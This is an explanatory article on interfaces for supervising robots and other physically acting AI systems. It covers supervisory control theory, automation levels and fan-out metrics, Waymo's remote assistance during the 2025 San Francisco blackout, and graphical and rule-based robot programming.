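# Human interfaces for supervising robots and other physically acting AI systems

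## What supervising a robot involves

Supervision interfaces are the screens, microphones, program editors and controls through which a person directs a machine that otherwise acts by itself. The machine may be a factory arm, a driverless car or a rover on another planet. The person is the supervisor, or "operator" in much of the engineering literature. The supervisor states what should happen, watches it happen and steps in when it goes wrong, but does not steer each movement. Much of the theory comes from aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of process plants, where people divided work with machines in this way decades before robots were used in kitchens.

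Suppose a supervisor tells a two-armed robot at a dining table to "clear the table". The robot's motors cannot execute a sentence, so the order has to pass through several layers, each a different form of the same instruction: the sentence, a task plan, a set of parameters and finally motor commands.

### From the sentence to the motors

An instruction in ordinary language can leave the intended result unclear. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a sentence directly into robot movements. For this model, "clean up the dining table" means putting food in a to-go box, utensils in a plastic bussing box and trash in the rubbish bin. The table-clearing task in *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) instead ends with two bowls in a dish-drying basket, the blue one on top of the green one, and two plates and a cup left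 where they were. If a supervisor expected the first result from a robot built for the second, the robot would leave the plates and cup on the table, even though it had done exactly what its developers intended. The supervisor, the developer or a language model making its best guess has to link the words to particular objects, places and actions, which is called grounding.

The next layer is the task plan, an ordered list of primitives, which are ready-made robot actions such as "grasp" or "move to pose". According to a review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), clearing a table takes 10 to 20 two-armed actions over several minutes. A language model can write the list. *VoLo* (2026) gives the model the camera view and the task sentence, and prompts it to list single actions in order, such as a pick-and-place or a push. It also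 prompts the model to include steps that the sentence omits but physics requires, such as moving an obstacle. The plan can therefore contain movements that the supervisor never asked for, and a supervisor who would object to one of them, such as moving a lit candle, first has to find it in the list.

"Pick up the blue bowl" leaves some parameters open, such as which arm to use, which point on the rim to grasp and how wide to open the gripper. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes how one program, Agent2Act, sets them. A language model proposes candidate motion targets, gripper commands and an outcome that should be observable afterwards. Agent2Act checks whether the arm can reach each target and whether the command has a permitted form. It then runs the highest-ranked candidate that passes, or returns the reasons for rejection so that the model can revise. The motors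 ultimately receive a stream of numbers, typically a target position or speed for every joint, updated many times a second.

| Layer | Content for the blue bowl (numbers illustrative) | An error that can arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Clear the table" | The supervisor wanted the cup gone as well |
| Task plan | Right arm grasps the bowl, hands it to the left arm, left arm sets it in the basket | The blue bowl goes in before the green one |
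| Parameters | Grasp point on the rim, gripper opening of 40 mm | The grasp point lies 15 mm outside the rim |
| Motor commands | A target angle for each joint, 100 times a second | The gripper closes late and the bowl slips |

Mistakes made at a higher layer of control pass down to the lower ones. A reachability check will accept a grasp of the wrong bowl, because it doesn't test whether that is the bowl the supervisor wanted. A correct order doesn't guarantee the right result either. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* points out that an executable command does not establish that the robot has completed the operation, so Agent2Act records the model's proposals, the issued commands and the observed outcomes separately.

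Some robots have no readable layer between the instruction and the movement, so the supervisor has no intermediate steps to inspect or edit. *FineART* (2026) describes vision-language-action models of this kind as "flat". They go straight from a sentence and an image to actions, and according to the paper they cannot track progress through a task of several minutes. The paper contrasts them with hierarchical systems, in which one model plans and another executes. The supervisor of a flat model can still break the task into steps by hand. The developers of GR-3 ran their robot both on a single general order and on a series of smaller ones, such as "put the paper cup into the rubbish bin".

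People work at different layers of this stack, depending on the interface. A graphical interface shows objects, places and actions on a screen for people to point at, drag or connect. A language interface takes a typed or spoken sentence. Code specifies the actions, their parameters, and any conditions or repetitions. Designers also combine these interfaces. Users of *SHRIMP* (2026), for example, write a request in ordinary language, read its breakdown into primitives and verify the plan by running it in simulation.

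### Supervisory control and its five functions

Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before language models existed. A person sets goals and intervenes occasionally, while a computer closes the control loop by measuring the state of the world, comparing it with the target and correcting the difference. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize what happened for the manager.

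Their report also gives a broader definition, which includes a computer that expands a command into detailed actions and carries them out without feedback. If a guest nudges the bowl, an arm that tracks it while reaching can correct its path, but an arm that computed its path once at the start will miss. In both cases the supervisor sees and acts through the computer and, as Sheridan and Hennessy observe, may not know which kind of machine it is.

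In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the computer's work between a human side and a task side. One computer on the human side exchanges commands and advice with the person in human-oriented language, and one or more on the task side run the automatic control. A limited channel or a time delay typically separates the two sides. One computer on the human side can serve many on the task side, which raises the question of how many robots a person can supervise, and there are formulas for addressing it.

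Sheridan's account of the human part is a cycle of five functions. Applied to the robot at the table, they come in this order:

1. Plan: decide how much to leave to the machine, the whole table or one bowl at a time.
2. Teach: give the instruction, in graphics, code, language or a mixture. Checking the robot's plan belongs here too, because until the arm moves a correction costs only another instruction.
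3. Monitor: watch the run, notice when it is failing and answer the robot's questions.
4. Intervene: stop the arm, guide it or take over its movement.
5. Learn: confirm what the robot achieved and correct the cause of what went wrong, so that the next plan is better.

Sheridan uses "teach" for giving commands, while the workshop report uses "instruct". His own 1984 list has a sixth entry, between monitoring and intervening, for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The extra entry is useful because a person can watch a robot without knowing that it has failed.

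The functions repeat at different speeds. In the workshop report, the supervisor makes small adjustments during monitoring in a fast inner loop, gives a new instruction a moderate time after intervening, and applies what they have learned to planning only after a long delay. For example, a supervisor might adjust a grasp point within seconds, reissue an order within a minute, and notice after two weeks that the robot always has trouble with shallow bowls.

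No supervisor can follow everything that happens in such a system. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore ask that the interface supply exactly the information a decision needs, in the clearest form, and draw attention to failures. It should also suggest what to do, or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. These requirements are hard to meet, and an interface can fail to meet them in either its input or its output.

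### Two gaps between person and machine

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gives those two failures names. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and what the interface lets the person order. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the state of the machine and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been reached. The user has to supply mentally any structure for bridging these gulfs that the designer does not provide.

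When a user instructs a robot, the interface determines whether they can express what they want at all, and whether they can do so briefly. The robot arm in *R³* (2026) pushes coloured blocks around a board and accepts only a few types of short instruction: move a block to a location, move it in some direction or next to another block, push one block into another, or separate two blocks. Anybody who wants a particular arrangement has to translate it into a series of these instructions. In *R³* a second model does the translating, but a person instructing the arm directly would have to do the same work.

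A richer command language shortens the distance between what a supervisor wants and what the commands express, but it is less general. Hutchins and colleagues explain that commands matched to the task make frequent jobs easy to specify, while a job that does not break down into the available terms becomes hard or impossible to order. For example, a "clear table" button works well for clearing the whole table, but it gives the supervisor no way to exclude the wine glasses.

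They illustrate the return path with a water tank. A user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the user has to remember successive readings and work out the rate. Displaying the rate itself removes the arithmetic. A robot's supervisor has the same difficulty when the screen shows that the left gripper has closed to 4 mm (an illustrative figure). Even if the number is correct, the supervisor still has to work out whether a 4 mm gap means the gripper is holding the bowl.

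Two later proposals extend the scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a "gulf of envisioning", the distance between what people intend to do with a language model and the prompts they write. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) adds a gulf of abstraction, which takes over the mental work of forming an intention and judging the outcome. Both apply to the robot at the table. "Clear the table" is easy to type, but it is harder to realise that the instruction should have mentioned the glasses. The original two gulfs are enough to trace an order to the robot and its result back to the person.

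### What physical action changes

Norman's gulfs came out of work on computer screens, where mistakes are usually easy to undo. Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation", defined it partly by rapid, reversible operations whose effects the user sees immediately. A robot can move a misplaced cup back, but some of its actions can't be reversed, such as breaking a bowl. The screen can also misrepresent what the robot has done. Dragging a file's icon into a folder moves the file, but dragging a picture of a bowl into a basket only sends the robot an order, so the screen may show the bowl in the basket while the real one is on the floor.

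The scene also keeps changing while the supervisor thinks. In the handover in *Beyond Policy Patches*, the left gripper has to hold the bowl's rim securely before the right one lets go; if the left grasp is shallow, the bowl falls on release. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls 30 cm and that the video reaches the supervisor with a latency (delay) of 0.3 seconds. The fall takes √(2 × 0.30 / 9.8), or about 0.25 seconds, so the bowl has landed before the screen shows it leaving the gripper, and even an alert supervisor can't react in time. The robot's own fast control loop has to prevent the drop, for instance by opening the right gripper only after a sensor has confirmed the left one's hold.

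Slower changes need a different remedy. For example, if a guest takes back a glass, a plan that was correct a minute ago will still include a step for handling it. Agent2Act runs each action for only a limited time before taking a new observation, which limits how outdated its information can get.

Finally, the supervisor sees only what the sensors send. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) cites Shoshana Zuboff's description of a paper mill whose operators once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Later they sat above it in a soundproof glass room, and their meters did not give them the same information. Similarly, somebody standing at the dining table might hear the bowl scrape as it begins to slip, but a supervisor watching a camera image may not be able to tell a shallow grasp from a secure one.

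### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that better automation makes part of the problem worse, even though a robot that rarely fails rarely needs its supervisor. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for any of them.

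The operator's main remaining task is to take over when the automation fails, but supervising erodes the skills this requires. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching overcorrects like a beginner, and then cannot tell whether a problem comes from the process or from the last correction. Operators learn how the process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know its current state, which takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once acts on minimal information. Yet a takeover usually means that something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

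The owner installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Even an attentive operator cannot verify decisions in real time when a computer makes them faster and from more data. Bainbridge concludes that if people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even where this is technically second best. By that reasoning, a robot with a readable task plan has an advantage over one controlled by a flat model, even when the robot with the flat model moves better.

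Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. Norman describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before it recovered.

Norman, however, blames such cases on missing feedback rather than on automation itself. He argues that if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead, the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. In support, he cites a crash in which no automation was at fault. The first officer failed to notice that the captain, who seldom answered callouts anyway, was incapacitated.

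Norman's remedy addresses the late discovery of faults but does less for lost skill, and he grants that reliance on automatic systems may have degraded manual ability. The two arguments are therefore more complementary than competing. For example, a robot may warn its supervisor in good time that a bowl is wedged between its two grippers, but someone who has not moved the arm by hand for months will have no recent practice in freeing it.

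Whether the argument carries over from plants to robots depends partly on how often the robot fails, since frequent failures give its supervisor practice. Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, and that the most successful systems, where intervention is rarest, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The owner of a household robot is in that later generation's position from the first day, able to clear a table but without experience of doing it through a pair of mechanical arms. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), an article that reuses her title, was still proposing research on the issues she had raised decades earlier.

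Her own suggestions were modest. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She also suggested that the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and causes little loss. A robot arm over an empty table meets that condition, but one holding a full bowl of soup may not.

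## Choosing the level of command and the number of robots per person

Either the interface designer or the supervisor decides how detailed each order will be. This choice, called the level of command, limits how many robots one person can supervise. If an order covers ten seconds of work, the supervisor must give another ten seconds later, while an order that covers ten minutes leaves time for other robots.

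### Movements, waypoints, tasks and goals

| Level of command | Order to the table-clearing robot | Order to a driverless car | Left to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | "Left gripper 5 cm down" | "Steer three degrees right" | Reaching and holding the commanded position |
| Waypoints | "Go above the bowl, then above the basket" | "Drive to this point, then to that one" | The path between the points |
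| Task | "Put the blue bowl in the basket" | "Pass the parked lorry" | The grasp or path, and the speed |
| Goal | "Clear the table" | "Take the passenger to the airport" | Which tasks to do, and in what order |

Commanding a robot's movements directly works even when the robot has no primitive for the job or cannot recognise the object, because the person supplies the judgement. However, it requires constant attention. A steered arm does nothing useful once the person looks away, whereas an arm given a task carries on, though often less skilfully than a practised person would steer it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calls this ability to keep working without attention "neglect tolerance", and treats it as a joint product of the robot's autonomy and the interface.

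A higher-level command, such as "clear the table", is shorter but easier to misunderstand. A supervisor therefore has reason to use high-level commands for routine work and switch to lower-level ones when something awkward happens, such as a bowl getting wedged between two grippers. An interface that allows switching has to show which level is active, or the supervisor may nudge a joystick while the robot is still following its own plan.

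### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. In the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000, they run roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
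3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then necessarily informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to a busy supervisor. If the table-clearing robot has chosen a grasp and nobody answers, it stands still at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Which is safer depends on what the robot is holding and who is waiting for it.

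Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens objected that a single scale doesn't show which function the computer has taken over. They separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. One robot might find every object on the table but leave the supervisor to choose the next one. Another might need the supervisor to mark the objects on a camera image, then choose the order itself. Both could be called "half automated", but their supervisors need different interfaces, one that makes it easy to choose an object and one that shows the objects clearly.

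They also proposed criteria for setting the levels. A designer should first ask how the automation affects the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. By those criteria, a robot could reasonably choose its own grasp for a plastic cup but ask before touching a crystal one, even if it is equally good at grasping both.

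### An action-level interface against a gamepad

The obvious argument for steering a robot by hand is that automation can be unreliable. In 2020, White, Bisland and colleagues tested this argument in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, using a humanoid robot that had to stack three cups into a pyramid. With a gamepad, participants steered the robot's motions directly. With a graphical interface, they chose "pick" or "place" and selected a marked object or position in the camera image, and the robot computed the movement.

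The 25 participants were about 22 years old on average, and 96% had an engineering or technical background. They used the interfaces in random order, with five minutes of practice and five minutes for the task on each. In a second experiment they used only the graphical interface, while the experimenters made the robot misposition its gripper in 15%, 30% or 45% of pickups. The robot inferred a failed grasp when the cup's marker did not rise. A window then let the participant try again, cancel, or continue if the alarm was false. In a pilot study this detector had caught over 95% of grasping errors, but up to 30% of its alarms could be false.

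With no errors added, the graphical interface was significantly faster than the gamepad (p < 0.001) and scored better on every part of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload. Completion time rose with the error rate. This is to be expected, because if every mispositioned grasp fails and each retry is independent, three cups take an average of 3 / (1 − p) attempts, where p is the error rate. That is about 3.5 attempts at 15%, 4.3 at 30% and 5.5 at 45%.

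The only significant difference in the questionnaire was that participants reported more frustration at a 45% error rate than at 15%. Nineteen of the 25 preferred the graphical interface at the lower error rates, and only one switched to the gamepad at 45%. White and colleagues conclude that high-level control is robust to unreliable autonomy if the interface can handle the most frequent errors.

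The result depends heavily on how easily people could correct the robot's errors. The experimenters introduced exactly the kind of error that the window was built to repair, and a missed cup delayed the task by only a few seconds. Participants did not use the gamepad again in the second experiment, so they compared an unreliable robot with their memory of steering it. With 25 participants, the failure to find a difference in workload is also weak evidence that there is none. The robot was from an earlier generation and located cups by printed markers. The study does show that people don't necessarily go back to steering a robot that fails nearly half its grasps, provided that a retry takes one click.

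### How many robots one person can supervise

Each retry takes the supervisor's attention, which matters more when other robots are waiting. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) introduced quantities for measuring this demand on attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to get it going again, including time spent looking at the screen and thinking.

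A robot's cycle lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the supervisor for IT of that. The share of the supervisor's time that one robot takes, its attention demand, is therefore IT / (NT + IT). One person has one full share to give, so the greatest number of identical robots, the fan-out, is the inverse:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a table-clearing robot works for 240 seconds on one instruction, and giving it the next takes 30 seconds. The supervisor can instruct eight other robots while the first one works, so the fan-out is 270 / 30, or 9. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds raises the fan-out to 17, and so does doubling the neglect time to 480 seconds. A better interface can therefore increase the fan-out as much as a more capable robot can.

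Interaction time is hard to measure directly because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person keeps going and how long each stays active, then calculate the interaction effort from the two.

The formula describes a supervisor who turns to each robot at exactly the right moment. Real robots finish or fail at irregular times, and some have to wait. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, and her colleagues added this waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

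fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They counted three kinds of waiting: while the supervisor works out what the robot needs, while the robot queues behind others, and while the supervisor has not noticed that it needs anything. If the robots in the example wait 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 9 to 240 / 60 + 1, or 5. In a simulation of drones that Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, including the waits cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and the largest part of that cut came from supervisors failing to notice that a drone needed something. Counting the waits is cautious, since a robot in a queue takes up none of the supervisor's time, but the robot isn't doing any work either. The queue also gets longer with every robot added, so WT has to come from a trial or simulation with roughly the intended number of robots.

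False alarms lower fan-out further. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the original formula for leaving them out. If three alarms in ten are false and each takes as long to dismiss as a real one takes to resolve, the operator spends about 43 seconds per real problem instead of 30. With no waiting time, fan-out in the example then drops from 9 to between 6 and 7.

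### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, operates the largest published example of such an arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent.

Agents work from a common pool, so the ratio does not mean that each one watches 43 cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an agent gives advice and then returns to the pool. The car's own software decides whether to use the advice. The workload from 43 cars depends on how often they ask for help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this rate, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora, a driverless-truck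 company, wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo replied that its requests per mile were falling over time and that the raw number was "not material" to judging its software.

We can still bound the missing rate by assuming that a request takes an agent 30 seconds and that agents are busy 70% of the time. Neither number comes from Waymo.

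- One agent handles 3,600 × 0.7 / 30 = 84 requests an hour.
- Seventy agents handle 5,880, or about 5,900.
- Spread over 3,000 cars, that is about two requests per car per hour.

Waymo also reports weekly totals of over 4 million miles and 400,000 rides, an average of roughly 24,000 miles and 2,400 rides an hour. On the same assumptions, the agents could answer one request every four miles, or between two and three per ride, which looks like ample capacity on an ordinary day.

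The true figure could be higher or lower. Waymo describes a typical exchange as lasting "only seconds", and reports that the cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. Both would leave agents more time. But the 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and agents may take only the kinds of request they are certified for.

### The San Francisco power outage

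An hourly average does not show whether requests arrive evenly or in bursts. The same assumed agents can clear 140 requests a minute when fully busy and normally receive 98. If 400 extra requests arrive at once and the agents work in order of arrival, the last of the 400 waits nearly three minutes. Ordinary requests keep arriving, so the agents can reduce the backlog by only 42 requests a minute, and clearing it takes nine and a half minutes. During that time, a car in another city that draws on the same pool also has to wait. Over the whole day, the extra requests raise the agents' average workload only from 70% to 70.2%.

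On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog.

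Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller chronology. Some traffic signals were already out at noon, and the cars handled them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual volume and answers slowed down, so cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

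Not all of those stops were cars waiting for an agent, as Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. The figure also counts stops, not cars, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports it as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Even the city does not know how long the cars stood, because Waymo treats the durations as confidential.

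Waymo representatives said the surge in requests caused both the slow assistance and the unanswered calls to its hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, that the cellular network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. This may have happened to some cars, but a car without a connection cannot add to a queue of requests, so lost contact does not explain the overload that Waymo admits to.

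The waiting disrupted emergency services, according to city records. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, perhaps because cars without passengers still had to cross dark intersections to return to their depots.

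Fan-out treats robots as independent, but the robotaxis in the streets depended on one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed in the images that some were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival doesn't account for this. If the car at the front of a line is the three-hundredth to get an answer, the cars behind it stay stuck until then, even if they get their answers sooner.

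Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here. On the ten-level scale, driving was fully automatic, but whenever a car asked for confirmation, the decision to cross was at level 5, and the car did not move until a person approved. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and each one was sensible on its own.

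One remedy is to have more agents on duty. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings, now at George Mason University, says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But relying on staffing alone gets expensive. To answer all 400 requests in the example within 30 seconds, Waymo would need 400 agents free at once, nearly six times the number it has on duty.

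Waymo has mainly reduced its cars' need to request help. An internal alert now warns of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at the company, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". A single human decision therefore lengthens the neglect time of every car in the region at once, but a wrong decision also affects every car.

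A setting designed for blackouts does not help when cars get stuck for other reasons. KQED (2026) reported that on July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. It is unclear whether a shortage of agents contributed. Since July 1, California law has required companies to let emergency services reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, but this limit does not apply to how long a car waits for an agent's answer.

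## Giving instructions with graphical tools and code

With graphical tools and program code, people specify a robot's instructions action by action or condition by condition, which leaves little for the software to infer. But they have to foresee the situations the robot will meet.

### Teach pendants

A teach pendant is a handheld control panel for an industrial arm. A worker uses it to move the gripper through a series of positions, saving each one as a waypoint. The arm later replays the waypoints in order. A worker could program an arm to clear a table this way, but the program would work only if every bowl stood exactly where it stood during teaching.

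In the doctoral thesis *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, Gargioni explains why changing a robot's task is expensive. Each large manufacturer has its own programming language, such as ABB's RAPID or KUKA's KRL. To make a change, a specialist often has to interrupt the program, teach the waypoints again or rewrite code, then repeat the simulation and the tests.

Graphical screens remove some sources of error. According to The Robot Report's *How humans tell robots what to do* (2019), written by an employee of a parts supplier, they restrict input to valid ranges and units. A range check will reject an opening of 400 mm on a gripper that opens to 80 mm, but it will accept 40 mm even if the bowl to be gripped needs 60 mm (illustrative figures).

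### "Clear the table" in blocks and in rules

In block programming, people drag puzzle-like pieces onto a canvas and join them into a program. Google's Blockly and the children's language Scratch are the best-known examples. Trigger-action rules have the form "if this happens, then do that", which many people know from smart-home services. Here is "clear the table" as a block program:

```
when the program starts
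    repeat while [there is a dish on the table]
        pick up any dish
        put it in the basket
```

And here it is as a set of rules:

```
1. If the program started, and there is a dish on the table, then pick up any dish
2. If I picked up a dish, then put it in the basket
3. If I put down a dish, and there is a dish on the table, then pick up any dish
```

Both versions follow the conventions used for a simulated household robot in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each rule contains exactly one action and fires once, at the moment its event occurs. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

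The block program shows the order of the work at a glance, while a reader of the rules has to notice that the action in rule 1 causes the event in rule 2. But rules make it easier to handle dishes that arrive late. If a guest puts down another glass after the block program's loop has ended, the robot leaves it on the table. With the rules, adding one more is enough to handle this case: "If a dish appeared on the table, and my hands are empty, then pick up any dish".

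Suppose the gripper closes beside the bowl and the robot reports no error. The block program continues to the put-down step with an empty gripper, detects the bowl still on the table and tries again. If the bowl is stuck, this loop never ends. Under the rules, the event "I picked up a dish" never occurs, so no further rule runs and the robot stands still.

Exceptions can conflict with existing rules. If the owner adds "If I picked up a wine glass, then put it on the sideboard", and the robot counts a glass as a dish, rule 2 still applies, so two rules specify different actions for the same event. With an if-else piece in the block program, the author has to choose between them.

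Both versions use the word "any", which leaves the robot to decide what counts as a dish and whether the green bowl should go into the basket before the blue one.

### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions so that the robot keeps rechecking whether it still needs to do something. Game developers invented the format for computer-controlled characters. For one bowl, a tree might look like this:

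```
Fallback
    Is the bowl in the basket?
    Sequence
        Fallback
            Is the gripper holding the bowl?
            Pick up the bowl
        Put the bowl in the basket
```

Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, explain how such a tree runs. At a fixed frequency, a signal called a tick travels from the top of the tree towards the leaves. Every node that receives it returns success, failure or "running". A sequence tries its children in order and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback also tries its children in order, but stops at the first success and fails only if they all fail. Conditions succeed or fail immediately, while actions may run over many ticks.

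At first, the bowl is on the table and the gripper is empty. Both conditions fail, so the robot picks up the bowl. On a later tick the second condition succeeds, and the robot carries the bowl to the basket. If the bowl slips on the way, the second condition fails again and the robot goes back to pick it up, even though nobody wrote an instruction about slipping. If a guest puts the bowl in the basket by hand, the first condition succeeds and the robot leaves it alone. Returning to pick up the bowl becomes a problem if the bowl has broken, because the tree has no condition for that.

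Styrud, of the robot manufacturer ABB, and his colleagues built a drag-and-drop editor for these trees. The user first assembles the conditions that describe the goal, and a rendered picture shows the scene they describe, so the user can spot a misplaced cube before any program exists. An assistant then proposes a tree, using a language model, a planner that adds actions to fulfil the conditions, and a search that keeps trying variations in the background. Users can lock nodes to prevent the assistant from changing or removing them.

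In the simulation window, each node's border turns green for success, red for failure, yellow for running, or grey if the tick did not reach it. The user can advance one tick at a time. When the simulated robot does something odd, the colours show which condition caused it. A recording of the arm's movement alone would not show this.

Sixty people tried versions of the editor. With the full assistant, they solved the tasks better than without any assistant, and better than the assistant did alone. However, the tasks contained no random events, because early tests suggested that novices could not build trees that handled such events in the 15 minutes allowed per task. The experiment therefore did not test how behaviour trees react to unexpected events, which is the main reason for using them.

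People with different skills can also divide the work. *Persona-Based Process Design for Assistive Human-Robot Workplaces for Persons with Disabilities* (2026) proposes that a robot expert design the whole tree, while non-experts write and maintain the individual arm movements in a block language. The non-experts don't have to work on the tree, but their edits can still break it. For example, if the tree assumes that "hand over the part" ends with an empty gripper, an edit that leaves the gripper closed will make a later step fail.

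### Which mistakes each notation invites

Ayalew and colleagues tested four ways of programming the same robot. They recruited participants online and analysed the work of 409, after excluding 65 who submitted empty programs or failed attention checks. About a third had some programming experience. Each participant learned one of the four ways from a tutorial and wrote programs for three of ten household tasks, such as bringing a toy from an unknown room to the playroom.

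Two of the notations were sequential blocks and trigger-action rules. The other two used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. In the "goal-only" version, the user stated the desired end state and gave it a high, medium or low priority. In the "full" version, the user also had to list every relevant action and every condition the robot should take into account.

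A program counted as correct only if it produced the right result in every simulated trial, with five random starting situations for tasks that varied.

| Notation | Incorrect programs | Average number of blocks | Confidence in own program (1 to 5) | Typical mistakes, apart from overlooked situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential blocks | 28% | 6.2 | 4.1 | No loop, or a loop with the wrong condition |
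| Trigger-action rules | 32% | 10.2 | 4.3 | Conflicting rules, missing rules, wrong event |
| Goal only | 40% | 2.8 | 4.1 | Steps in place of an end state, no clear priority |
| Goal, states and actions | 49% | 8.7 | 3.6 | Missing states or actions |

The full version did significantly worse than the other three, and sequential blocks did better than goals alone. The remaining differences could be due to chance. Average writing times ranged from 4.3 to 5.3 minutes and did not differ significantly, so the goal-only programs used fewer blocks but were not measurably faster to write.

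In three of the four notations, the most frequent mistake was overlooking a situation that could arise. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, nearly half of the participants with incorrect programs in each of those groups made this mistake. (The shares are approximate because the supplement gives 147 participants with incorrect solutions, but its percentages imply 170.) In one task, either coffee or mail would turn up on the porch, and some people wrote a program that moved only one of them, an oversight that changing the notation doesn't correct.

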